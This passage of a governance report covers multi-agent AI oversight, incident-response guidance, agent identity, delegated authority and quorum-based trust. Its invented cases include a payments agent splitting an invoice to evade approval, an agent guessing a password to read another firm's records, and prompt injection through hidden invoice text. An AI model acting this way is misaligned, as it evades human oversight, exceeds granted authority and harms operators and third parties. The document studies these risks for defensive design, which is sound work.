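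| Authorisation (keeping agents within the authority they have) | The organisation rechecks authority before each sensitive action | The marketplace delays deals so that people can intervene | An organisation can cap its own agents' spending, but nobody can shut down stray copies everywhere |
| Oversight (letting people follow events and step in) | The organisation limits each reviewer's workload | The marketplace looks for patterns that no participant can see, such as matching price rises | An organisation can monitor its own agents, but nobody ensures that people can read what agents send each other |
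| Evaluation (establishing that the system is fit for use) | The organisation tests all its agents together | Participants test their agents jointly | An organisation tests its agents against simulated hostile partners |

Gradient Institute illustrates the loss of control with a hypothetical purchase. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could probably cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the servers, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have required the agent to seek confirmation before committing, but only the marketplace could have given every deal a cooling-off period.

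A standard should therefore assign each requirement to a party that can meet it. The buyer, for example, could not detect price-fixing across the marketplace, because it sees only its own negotiations. ITU's three levels also leave open who pays when agents from two companies cause a loss. At the federated tier, participants can allocate that liability in the agreement they sign before their agents meet.

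Some controls have no obvious owner. If a malicious tool spreads through several public registries, no single operator can withdraw it everywhere. Gradient Institute adds that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for halting other people's business. Companies also rarely publish failures they contain internally, so people who draft standards learn mostly from dramatic public cases.

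The tiers organise the problem rather than measure it. Consulting industry in mid-2026, Gradient Institute found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately, apart from coding agents that start helpers and simple handovers between specialised agents. Many of the failures it describes in open environments have not yet occurred at scale. It argues for building shared monitoring and emergency stops early because adding them later would cost more. That is plausible, but the evidence for controls within a single organisation is much firmer.

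### When stronger duties should apply

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* announced a memo from a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The memo sets out five areas for action:

- identifying agents and models, through standard IDs and registries
- evaluating how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude
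- monitoring them continuously, with automatic containment
- reporting incidents before they spread
- using liability, insurance and procurement to reward careful behaviour.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF already support parts of the first four within one organisation. Liability and insurance can make carelessness expensive even for a company that follows no framework. A model registry would be easier to maintain than a register of agents, since thousands of agents can share a model, but it would not record what each agent may do. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposed registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting as a basis for public oversight. AI Frontiers has since proposed "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave once in use.

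Despite the memo's title, the foundation's announcement gives no numerical thresholds. Thresholds matter because automatic containment would be excessive for two agents that arrange meetings but could be essential in a busy market. A threshold could be based on how much money agents can commit before people can stop them. If agents in a marketplace commit 50,000 euros a minute and staff need 20 minutes to respond, up to 1 million euros is at risk. A standard could require an automatic halt whenever the amount at risk exceeds what the operator could repay.

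It is also unsettled who would apply such a threshold. The agenda for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), a seminar that followed the 40-expert workshop, included the question of which actors were best placed to carry out the five actions. Gradient Institute's tiers suggest that the answer depends on the environment. A marketplace operator could enforce a halt on its own platform, but nobody could enforce one in an open environment.

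### The October 2026 key practices

For incidents, the most detailed recent guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It covers "SI agents", SI being the US government's 2026 term for AI. Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
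| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

Preparation includes limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which addresses the July 2026 failure, in which supposedly isolated agents built a message board. Organisations should also score incidents by severity, run drills, give outsiders a way to report harm, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says the guidance is aimed especially at models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA say it may also apply to organisations that deploy highly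 capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

The guidance separates two kinds of incident. In an SI control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and these compromise the limits the operator set on the task or on human oversight. In a cybersecurity incident, something threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or violates the law or security rules. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as three invented cases show:

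| Case | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A payments agent splits a 9,000-euro invoice in two so that neither half needs a manager's approval. Nobody told it to | Yes. It evaded human oversight | Probably not. It damaged no system and leaked no information |
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent email suppliers' bank details to a stranger | No. An attacker directed the action | Yes. Confidential information leaked |
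| The agent wants proof of a delivery, so it guesses a password and reads the freight company's records. Nobody told it to | Yes. It went far beyond its task | Yes. The freight company's system is the target |

The split invoice is a borderline case. The definition of a cybersecurity incident includes breaches of acceptable-use policies, but NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised financial transactions among the control incidents that can occur outside cybersecurity.

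The second case is a prompt injection, which the guidance counts as an instruction even though it comes from an attacker. The distinction helps the company choose a remedy. After an injection, it should look at what the agent reads and what an attacker can do through it. After the split invoice, it should look at the model's behaviour and at the rule that checks each payment separately. But a company that recorded only SI control incidents would leave out prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents.

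Operators may also be unable to classify an incident at first. They have to search everything the agent read before they can rule out a hidden instruction, and an agent that begins by obeying an attacker might then do something the attacker never requested. The freight company is in a worse position because it sees only an intruder, while the agent's operator holds the evidence of what the agent was told. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance includes coordination with affected parties only as a voluntary practice, so a victim cannot insist on seeing the logs.

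The first response should therefore depend on what the agent is doing, and classification can wait:

To limit losses while the cause is unknown, the operator shall suspend an agent's access to the bank within 15 minutes of an alert about an unauthorised payment. To test this, the assessor triggers an alert at night without warning the staff. The operator passes if the bank refuses the agent's requests within 15 minutes.

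Organisations should also record near-misses, which the guidance defines as events that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be discovering that a payments agent could have edited its own audit log but never did.

### Paperwork and accountability

A common objection to management standards is that they certify paperwork. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a company has a process for handling risk and follows it. A company with thorough records can pass even if its payments agent follows any instructions it finds in an invoice. A buyer who takes the certificate as proof that the agent is secure may be worse off than one who knows that nobody has tested it.

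These standards make someone answerable. ITU notes that under current legal frameworks, accountability for agents still rests with humans, and a company cannot discipline software. Assigning responsibility in advance is especially useful when no single agent is at fault. If five agents each take a reasonable step and together pay an invoice twice, an investigator may find no decisive mistake. Gradient Institute suggests assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner, so that it does not depend on finding who was at fault.

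Both points are right, but naming an owner achieves little if the owner cannot do the job. Someone who spends eight hours a week overseeing 400 agents has 72 seconds a week for each. The owner also needs the authority to stop an agent and access to its logs. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has assigned responsibility, but evidence about the agent has to come from technical tests.

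Auditors can make the paperwork harder to fake by starting from evidence outside it. They could pick 20 agents from the bank's access log, telephone the registered owners, and ask each to explain what the agent does and then suspend it. If five owners have never heard of their agents, nobody is in charge of a quarter of the sample, even though the bank's inventory is complete.

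## Agent identity and delegated authority

An auditor who picks agents from a bank's access log can telephone their owners only if the log shows which agent made each request. It often doesn't, because many agents use a person's login or an account that several programs share. A service that receives a request from an agent may need to know four things:

- **Which agent is this?** For example, it could be the third running copy of a company's purchasing agent.
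- **Who answers for it?** This could be the head of purchasing.
- **What may it do?** It might have permission to spend up to 400 euros on office equipment.
- **Who passed it that authority?** This could be another agent, which received its own authority from the head of purchasing.

Which agent is acting, what it is allowed to do and who gave it permission are separate questions, and answering one rarely settles another. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A shop can also confirm that an agent is allowed to spend 400 euros without learning who gave it permission.

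"Agent" can mean a piece of software or one running instance of it. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish the two. Operators need to identify both. If an attacker hijacks one of fifty copies of the purchasing agent, the operator should stop that copy, but if the code has a flaw, the operator should stop all fifty.

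The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check these facts whenever the agent does something critical, so an altered agent could no longer use its old identity. This would catch many unauthorised changes, but would not reliably catch a silent update to a model that runs on the supplier's computers.

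### Passwords and service accounts

According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people often share their passwords with agents. Suppose a finance director shares a bank password with a payments agent. The bank's log then attributes the agent's payments to the director, who may never have seen them. The agent can do everything the director can, including changing the company's contact details, and the bank has no record that the director delegated anything. If the director changes the password to stop the agent, every other agent that uses the same password stops too.

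A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, keeps the director's actions separate from the agent's. But *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reuses an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to piece together what happened from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs. If other programs use the same account, the log may not show that the agent placed the orders.

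Many agents also hold API keys, which are fixed strings that give access to a service. NIST warns that these keys do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains one can use it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that reads many files may find such a key and use it to gain access that nobody meant to give it.

### Certificates, tokens, credentials and agent cards

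X.509 certificates, which also secure websites, tie a name to a cryptographic key. The agent's operator creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. A certificate authority checks the operator's right to the name and signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date. When the agent connects to a shop, the shop checks the authority's signature, the name and the date. It also asks the agent to sign a random number with the private key, so a thief who copied only the certificate cannot use it.

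The certificate authority vouches for the agent and can revoke its certificate by adding it to a public list or reporting its status online. A shop that doesn't check for revocation will accept a revoked certificate until it expires. Companies can reduce this risk by issuing certificates that last only hours. SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to running software, helps automate issuing them.

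OAuth 2.0 lets the buyer give the agent limited permissions without revealing a password. The buyer logs in to an authorisation server and approves what the agent has requested. The server then issues an access token, which lists the permitted actions (the scope), the service that may accept it and an expiry time. The agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks the server's signature and these limits. MCP uses OAuth as its main way to authorise agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

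The authorisation server signs the token and can revoke it, but a service that checks only the signature will accept a revoked token until it expires. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can also use it. An extension called DPoP prevents this in many cases by tying the token to a private key that the agent must use with every request. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows detailed permissions, such as "spend up to 400 euros at this shop" instead of "make purchases".

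A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others, like a professional licence. A trade register might issue one to confirm that an agent acts for a certain company. A shop dealing with the agent checks the register's signature, the expiry date and whether the agent holds the key named in the credential. The register typically revokes a credential by marking it as invalid on a published list. ITU notes that the shop has to trust the issuer as well as the credential, because a valid signature from an unknown issuer gives little assurance.

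A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without applying to a central authority. It leads to a document containing the owner's public keys, which the shop uses to check the agent's signature. Nobody vouches for the owner, so the check shows only that the agent controls the identifier. This is enough for the shop to recognise the agent on a later visit. The owner can usually replace the keys or deactivate the identifier, but some DIDs are derived directly from a key and cannot be revoked. Issuers often use DIDs in verifiable credentials to identify themselves and the holder.

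In A2A, a company can sign its agent's card. Other agents check the signature to confirm that the company published the card and that nobody has altered it since. The company vouches for its own agent, so a dishonest company can sign a false description. A company can withdraw a card by replacing it or retiring the signing key, but agents that have stored a copy may continue to use it.

No single mechanism answers all four questions by default:

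| Mechanism | Which agent? | Who answers for it? | What may it do? | Who passed on the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | Yes, if each copy has its own | The named organisation, if the authority verified it | No | No |
| OAuth access token | Often only the software, not the copy | Usually the person who approved the request | Yes | The person, but later steps need an extension |
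| Verifiable credential | If the issuer includes it | If the issuer includes it | If the issuer includes it | If each party issues a credential to the next |
| Decentralised identifier | Yes, as the holder of a key | No | No | No |
| Signed agent card | The agent's address, not the copy | The publisher, if the shop can tie the key to a known company | No. It lists abilities, not permissions | No |

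A company could give each copy of its purchasing agent a certificate and issue a separate access token for each task. Revoking a token would end that task without affecting the agent's identity.

### A delegation chain

Suppose a buyer grants agent A authority to spend 1,000 euros on office equipment within 24 hours, starting at 9:00. At 10:00, A grants agent B authority to spend 400 euros on a printer within one hour. Each grant is a signed record of who authorised whom, for what and until when.

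At 10:20, B tries to buy a printer for 500 euros. The buyer's payment service checks the request in four steps:

1. B's signature matches the key in A's grant to B, so B is the agent that A authorised.
2. A's signature matches the key in the buyer's grant to A, and the buyer's signature matches the buyer's account.
3. B's grant is within A's. A printer is office equipment, 400 euros is less than 1,000, and B's hour falls within A's 24.
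4. The request has to be within B's grant. The item and the time are acceptable, but 500 euros is more than 400, so the service refuses.

B can spend only what A passed on, even though A's own budget is larger. If the printer costs 500 euros, B has to ask A for a new grant.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes chains of this kind in which each step has a signed record, permissions "can only narrow, never expand", and any service can check the whole chain offline, without consulting a registry. Offline checks are fast and work even when the buyer's systems are down. But if the buyer revokes A's authority at 10:20, a service that checks offline could keep accepting B's requests until 11:00. Short-lived grants limit this risk. A service that checks for revocation should reject B's grant as soon as the buyer revokes A's.

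The purpose of a grant of authority is harder to check than its amount or expiry. If a grant lets an agent buy office equipment, for example, it is not obvious whether that includes a coffee machine. A list of permitted product codes would be narrower, but software could enforce it.

Now suppose A grants 400 euros to each of three agents, B, C and D. Every grant is valid, since 400 euros is less than 1,000, but the three agents can spend

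3 × 400 = 1,200 euros

If A can still use its own grant, the total rises to 2,200 euros. The chain check only ensures that no agent's limit exceeds A's. The buyer needs a condition on the total:

spending by A + B + C + D ≤ 1,000 euros

Better signatures cannot enforce this condition, because B's chain contains no information about C or D. It does not even record what B has already spent, so B could use the same 400-euro grant twice unless someone keeps count. A standard needs a further requirement:

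> To prevent agents from jointly exceeding a budget, the payment service shall deduct each purchase from the remaining balance of every grant in the chain that authorizes it, and refuse the purchase if any balance would fall below zero. The service shall check and deduct in a single step. To test this, the assessor grants A 1,000 euros, has A grant 400 euros to each of three agents, and has all three request 400 euros at the same moment. The service passes if it pays exactly two of the requests.

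Without the single step, B and C could make requests at the same moment, when 400 euros remains, and both could succeed. The requirement also depends on one service checking every purchase. If the three agents buy from different shops, no shop can calculate the total alone, so each has to contact the buyer's payment service before accepting an order, as card terminals contact a bank.

If purchases have to work offline, the service could instead reserve money when A delegates it. B and C would get 400 euros each and D only 200, with nothing left for A. This keeps total spending within the budget but can leave part of it unused. If B's printer costs 310 euros, the other 90 are unavailable until B returns them or its grant expires. The service has to make the reservations itself, because a hijacked A could promise the same money to several agents.

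### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST wants companies to build agent identity on existing standards. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and SCIM. SCIM is a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems, so it would help a company retire an agent from all of them at once.

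Many of the questions Booth and colleagues ask remain open, including whether the information in an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link that action to the person who approved it. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has compiled from several sources. This is the problem Yu described at the ITU workshop, and an access token for each source does not solve it.

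*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In its August post drawing on these responses, NIST criticises five common practices: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. It wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

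NIST's warning about human approval covers more than reviewer fatigue. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user, so the protocol warns against using elicitation to request sensitive information. A company with a good identity system might therefore still lose its benefits if a user answers an ordinary-looking request.

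*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. NIST had said the series would turn to the principles that durable agent systems need. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The project's planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples.

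NIST's approach suits companies well, since many can extend their existing login systems to agents. It offers less to a shop dealing with strangers' agents. The concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project, and NIST acknowledges in the August post that a business may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with a person or with an agent using that person's password. NIST mentions early work by the FIDO standards body on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

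A reader who commented on the August post objected to relying on identity, arguing that an agent can drift from what its user intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. The three agents that overspend together do this, as does an agent that obeys a hidden instruction while using its own credentials. Good credentials limit the damage and help investigators, but they do not show whether an identified agent deserves trust.

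### SG17's and the IETF's drafts

Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) has three draft Recommendations that deal mainly with the subject. The IETF's work is closer to the messages that agents and services exchange. The last column shows what each text could contribute to the example of agents A and B:

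| Text | Subject | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| X.dpidm-aAI (SG17) | Terminology and design guidelines for managing agents' identities | Common terms for the buyer, A, B and a running copy of either |
| X.aiidm (SG17) | A technology-neutral data model that links an agent to its controller, model and governance policies | Standard fields for recording who controls B and which model it uses |
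| X.AIA-dii-req (SG17) | Security requirements for connecting decentralised identity systems based on distributed ledgers | A way for a shop to check B's identity if B and the shop use different systems |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (IETF) | Identities for running software across several systems | A way for B to prove which program it is |
| Transaction Tokens (IETF) | Passing authorisation details along a chain of calls | A way to ensure that B's authority is narrower than A's |

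The two sets of texts could work well together, with X.aiidm defining what information an identity contains and IETF protocols carrying it. This depends on both organisations using "identity" in the same way, which they may not. In its summary of X.AIA-dii-req, SG17 writes that an agent's digital identity defines who the agent is, what it may do and whom it represents. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif instead defines agent identity as a credential for one specific agent instance, and describes authority separately as something a person, organisation or service grants within a defined scope.

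Keeping an agent's identity separate from its authority seems better. If B's identity included its authority, B would become a different agent when its grant expires at 11:00. A service that only needed to recognise B would also be told what B may buy. X.aiidm could avoid both problems by recording a grant as a link between two agents instead of a property of either one.

X.AIA-dii-req covers more of the security problem than the other two SG17 drafts. Its planned requirements include consistent revocation, recovery after a failure, safe delegation and disclosing no more information than necessary. But its title limits it to distributed ledgers, which are shared records kept by many computers with no single owner. A company can also publish a decentralised identifier on its own website without a ledger. Systems that do this may need separate requirements, even though they face many of the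 same threats.

SG17 is also preparing several technical reports on identity, including one on using DIDs and verifiable credentials for agents and another on "telco-grade" identity. With so many texts, SG17 is more likely to define the same terms twice. None of the published summaries mentions a joint limit for agents that share a budget. Transaction Tokens can narrow authority along one chain, but they do not add up spending across chains.

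Flanagan describes another IETF session on delegation and traceability between agents, and expects that deciding when to use such mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them.

### One company and the open web

ITU's identity session warned against a single solution for both companies and the open web. Within one company, a central system is usually better because the company already employs the people who answer for its agents and can disable an agent in one place. Decentralised identifiers would add little, because the company would control all the keys anyway. The main danger is that an attacker who steals the central signing key could create credentials for any agent. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the key in dedicated hardware and logging every credential it issues.

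Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within one task. If the agent combines their permissions, it could give one person a document that only another may read. Even a central system should therefore issue a separate token for each person and let the agent use only the one that applies to the request.

Large organisations may not have a single identity system to extend to AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the intelligence official Doug Cossa as the source for the claim that the US government has no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies. Each agency could issue its own credentials and accept those issued by the others, an arrangement called federation. The agencies would need common rules on how carefully to check an agent's owner, since an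 attacker would apply to the least careful agency.

The open web has no organisation that everyone trusts to issue identities. In *Re*, a comment on NIST's concept paper, the pseudonymous astral100 argues that agents there need portable identities so that they can change service providers without losing their history. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) avoid the need for a single world registry, whose operator could exclude agents from the market and might also see who looks up whom.

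A fraudster can quickly create a thousand decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and abandon each one after a complaint. ITU notes that identity systems for people work relatively well because societies enforce them, and that verifying an agent costs money. A shop that accepts an order on credit therefore needs someone to vouch for the buyer, such as a bank that guarantees payment or a trade register that confirms the company exists. An agent that only asks for the shop's opening hours doesn't need to identify itself.

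The most promising arrangement for the open web is probably to let agents' owners create their own identifiers, many issuers attach credentials to them, and each shop decide which issuers to accept. ITU mentions a possible model in the rulebook for the EU Digital Identity Wallet, under which sectors such as health and education set their own policies on sharing credentials. Shops would probably favour a few large issuers, which would make the arrangement less decentralised than it sounds. An agent rejected by all of those issuers would have little use for its identifier.

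### Traceability and privacy

The records that make delegated actions traceable, as ITU wants, can also expose the people agents act for. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees these instructions learns much more about the person than one that sees only a search for flights.

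The delegation chain has a similar problem. If a shop checks B's chain offline, it can read both the 400-euro limit and the buyer's original 1,000-euro budget, and raise its prices accordingly. The buyer's payment service could check the chain instead and tell the shop only whether it will pay for this order. The shop would learn less, but the payment service would see every purchase. Companies may accept this for their own agents, but a person might not want one provider to know about their medicines, gifts and job search.

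Flanagan is especially concerned about identifiers that let different services combine their records of one person. An agent can avoid this by using a different identifier with each shop. A credential issuer could keep a protected record linking the identifiers to a responsible person and open it only under an agreed procedure, such as a court order. The requirement might read:

> The agent's software shall use a different identifier and key with each shop to prevent shops from combining their records of a customer. To test this, the assessor has one agent buy from two shops and compares the identifiers, keys and credentials the shops received. The software passes if none match and the issuer can still trace both purchases to the responsible person.

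A shop can check for revocation by asking the issuer about one particular credential, but the issuer then learns where the agent is shopping. If the shop instead downloads the issuer's whole list of revoked credentials, the issuer does not learn which one the shop is checking, but the list may be several hours old. That delay is acceptable when an agent is buying a cheap printer, but a current answer may be worth the loss of privacy when the agent is requesting access to medical records.

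Separate identifiers cannot stop two shops from recognizing a customer who gives both the same delivery address or card number. They also require trust in the issuer, whose records would be valuable to thieves and governments. Companies are responsible for their own agents' actions, so they should be able to trace them routinely. For people's agents on the open web, it would be better to trace an action only when there is a dispute or a suspected crime, and to spread the records among several issuers so that none of them has a full record of a person's activity.

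## Trust by design beyond identity

An issuer that can trace an agent to a responsible person still cannot tell whether the agent's messages are true. If the freight company's agent falsely reports a delivery to the payments agent, an attacker may have hijacked the freight agent, or the freight agent may have confused two tracking numbers. The freight company may also want the supplier paid early, for instance because the supplier owes it money.

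Trust by design means building a system so that its parties can establish, check and withdraw trust in one another. Security by design, which means building in resistance to attack from the start, makes it less likely that an agent will be hijacked but does little about mistakes or conflicts of interest. If a payments company relies on a freight agent's delivery reports, identity helps it find out whom to hold responsible after something goes wrong. Under trust by design, the company would also compare the reports with the warehouse's records and decide in advance how a mismatch affects the agent's permissions.

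In its 2025 workshop record, ITU proposes decentralised identity and consensus mechanisms as "trust-by-design collaboration foundations", but does not define the phrase. Neither mechanism would detect the false delivery report.

### From establishing trust to revoking it

ITU has since assigned the subject to FG-TIDA, a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, which started in July 2026 and reports to SG17. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not issue them. In the group's terms of reference, ITU writes that "identity alone is insufficient" and that the core question is "whether, and under what conditions" others should trust an agent to act.

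According to ITU (2026), the focus group will develop common terms, trust frameworks, reference architectures and security benchmarks. Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026) reports that 42 member states and 400 participants backed the launch, and that the first full meeting is set for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris. The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) calls a focus group "a slow instrument" for such a fast-moving technology. The group's ideas on trust are at an early stage, and the terms of reference list the ideas below only as examples of work that participants could contribute.

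One example is a trust lifecycle, which treats trust as temporary. It covers establishing, continuously evaluating, degrading and revoking trust, with criteria for the evidence needed at each stage. ITU has not set those criteria, so this table uses illustrative ones to show how the payments company could assess the freight company's agent.

| Stage | Evidence | What the payments company allows |
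|---|---|---|
| Established | A trade register vouches for the freight company, and the agent's first 50 reports match the warehouse's records | The agent's reports can release payments of up to 500 euros |
| Evaluated | The company checks one report in ten, chosen at random | The same, as long as the checks find nothing wrong |
| Degraded | A checked report turns out to be false | Payments wait until the warehouse confirms the delivery |
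| Revoked | The freight company confirms that an attacker controls its agent | The payments agent's code discards the freight agent's messages, and staff recheck earlier payments |

Random checks take time to detect false reports. If the company checks one report in ten, an average of nine false reports get through before it catches the first. At 500 euros each, that could cost 4,500 euros. A company that cannot afford this has to check more reports or lower the limit, so how far it can trust the agent depends partly on how large a loss it can bear.

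ITU's list does not include restoring trust. If a standard left this out, the freight company might give its repaired agent a new identity, which would hide the agent's record. It would be better for the agent to keep its identity and repeat the first stage.

### The trust control plane

SG17's proposed control plane, which would authorise agents' actions, also appears in FG-TIDA's terms of reference. ITU divides it into policy decision points, policy enforcement points and trust signals. A decision point applies a company's rules to the evidence and decides what an agent may do. An enforcement point, such as the payment service, allows or blocks the action. Signals carry evidence and decisions between them. For the freight agent, the process might work as follows:

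1. The warehouse system signals that a delivery the freight agent reported never arrived.
2. The decision point verifies that the signal came from the warehouse and degrades its trust in the freight agent.
3. It sends the new rule to the payment service and to the purchasing agent, which also relies on delivery reports.
4. The payment service holds the next payment that depends on the freight agent.

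If the purchasing agent receives the new rule ten minutes late, it may act on another false report in the meantime. ITU wants the control plane to maintain "consistent trust state" across many agents, which requires a limit on such delays:

> To prevent an agent from using permissions it has lost, the payment service shall hold all payments that depend on outside agents if it has had no update from the decision point for 60 seconds. To test this, the assessor disconnects the service from the decision point, revokes trust in a test agent, waits 61 seconds and submits a delivery report from that agent. The service passes if it releases no payment.

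The drawback is that a failure of the decision point delays honest suppliers' payments too. An attacker could cause such delays by disabling the decision point.

Signals from other companies need more caution, because a rival could falsely report that the freight agent had been hijacked in order to take its business. ITU acknowledges that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across organisations, so each company probably needs its own decision point. The company could treat an outside warning as a reason to check more reports, and revoke trust only on evidence it can verify.

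FG-TIDA may also study behavioural signals, such as departures from an agent's usual pattern or the intent inferred from a series of its actions. If the freight agent normally reports 20 deliveries a day, 200 reports at midnight would be suspicious. However, a busy holiday season could look similar, and an attacker who sends one false report a day would stay within the usual pattern. These signals are more useful for deciding what to check than for proving that something is wrong.

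### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

The payments company can stop trusting the freight agent without anyone's consent. It needs agreement only for records it shares with others. For example, ten companies in a marketplace might keep a common list of banned agents, with one agent from each company voting on changes. The ITU recommends consensus mechanisms for collaboration between agents but does not specify any.

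The standard theory covers Byzantine faults, in which a participant may do anything, including sending different messages to different people. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that agreement over unsigned messages is possible only if more than two thirds of the participants are reliable. To tolerate *f* faulty participants, a group therefore needs *n* members, where

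*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Three companies cannot reliably agree if one of them is faulty. Suppose company A tells B to ban an agent, and C tells B that A said to keep it. B cannot tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C is lying. With a fourth company, the three reliable ones can compare what they received and follow the majority.

Signatures make lying about A's message much harder, because C would have to show B a message signed by A. If messages also arrive on time, agreement is possible with any number of faulty participants. On the internet, where messages may be late, practical protocols generally still need 3*f* + 1 participants, even with signatures.

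Ten agents can tolerate three faults if every decision needs seven votes. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members, and at most three of those can be faulty. Two conflicting decisions would therefore need a reliable agent to vote for both, which it will not do. If three agents never answer, the other seven can still reach a decision.

This guarantees that the reliable agents record the same decision, but the decision may be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes AI agents that review a request to give a software account more access. Every agent follows the voting protocol and signs its vote correctly, yet together they approve a change that breaks the system's security rules. In the marketplace, all ten agents could read the same forged complaint and unanimously ban an honest company's agent.

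### When agents share a weakness

Suppose each of the ten agents has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the probability that four or more occur together is

1 − Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10−*k*) ≈ 0.1%

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 3 and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from ten. If all ten share one weakness, such as the same flawed model, they fail together and the probability is 5%, about 50 times higher. Even a small shared risk matters. If there is a 1% chance that a common weakness compromises all ten, and the rest of each agent's 5% is independent, the probability of four or more failures is still about 1%.

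*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) says that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures. This is slightly misleading, because the theorem holds even if the faulty participants conspire. Independence matters when a designer estimates how many faults to expect. That estimate can also be wrong if the number of faults grows over time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that a compromise can spread from agent to agent, whereas the standard model assumes a fixed limit on the number of faulty participants.

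Different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

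*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of this correlation may come from questions whose answers were in the training data. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would have been if the agents had erred independently. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the errors in that study, so agreement was a poor sign that they were right.

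These studies measured mistakes rather than attacks, but attacks can also work on several models, as they did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Using models from different suppliers probably reduces the risk but does not justify the 0.1% figure.

Different models can also fail together because they read the same evidence. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose counting the smallest number of faulty sources that could affect enough voters to approve an action. If three votes out of five are enough and three voters read the same outdated data, the count is one. If three voters must all agree and each uses a separate source, the count is three, so the smaller group is safer by this measure. They prove that adding voters cannot raise the count if the number of votes needed stays the same. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, and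 the count is only as accurate as the operator's list of possible faults.

For the marketplace, a requirement could apply this idea directly:

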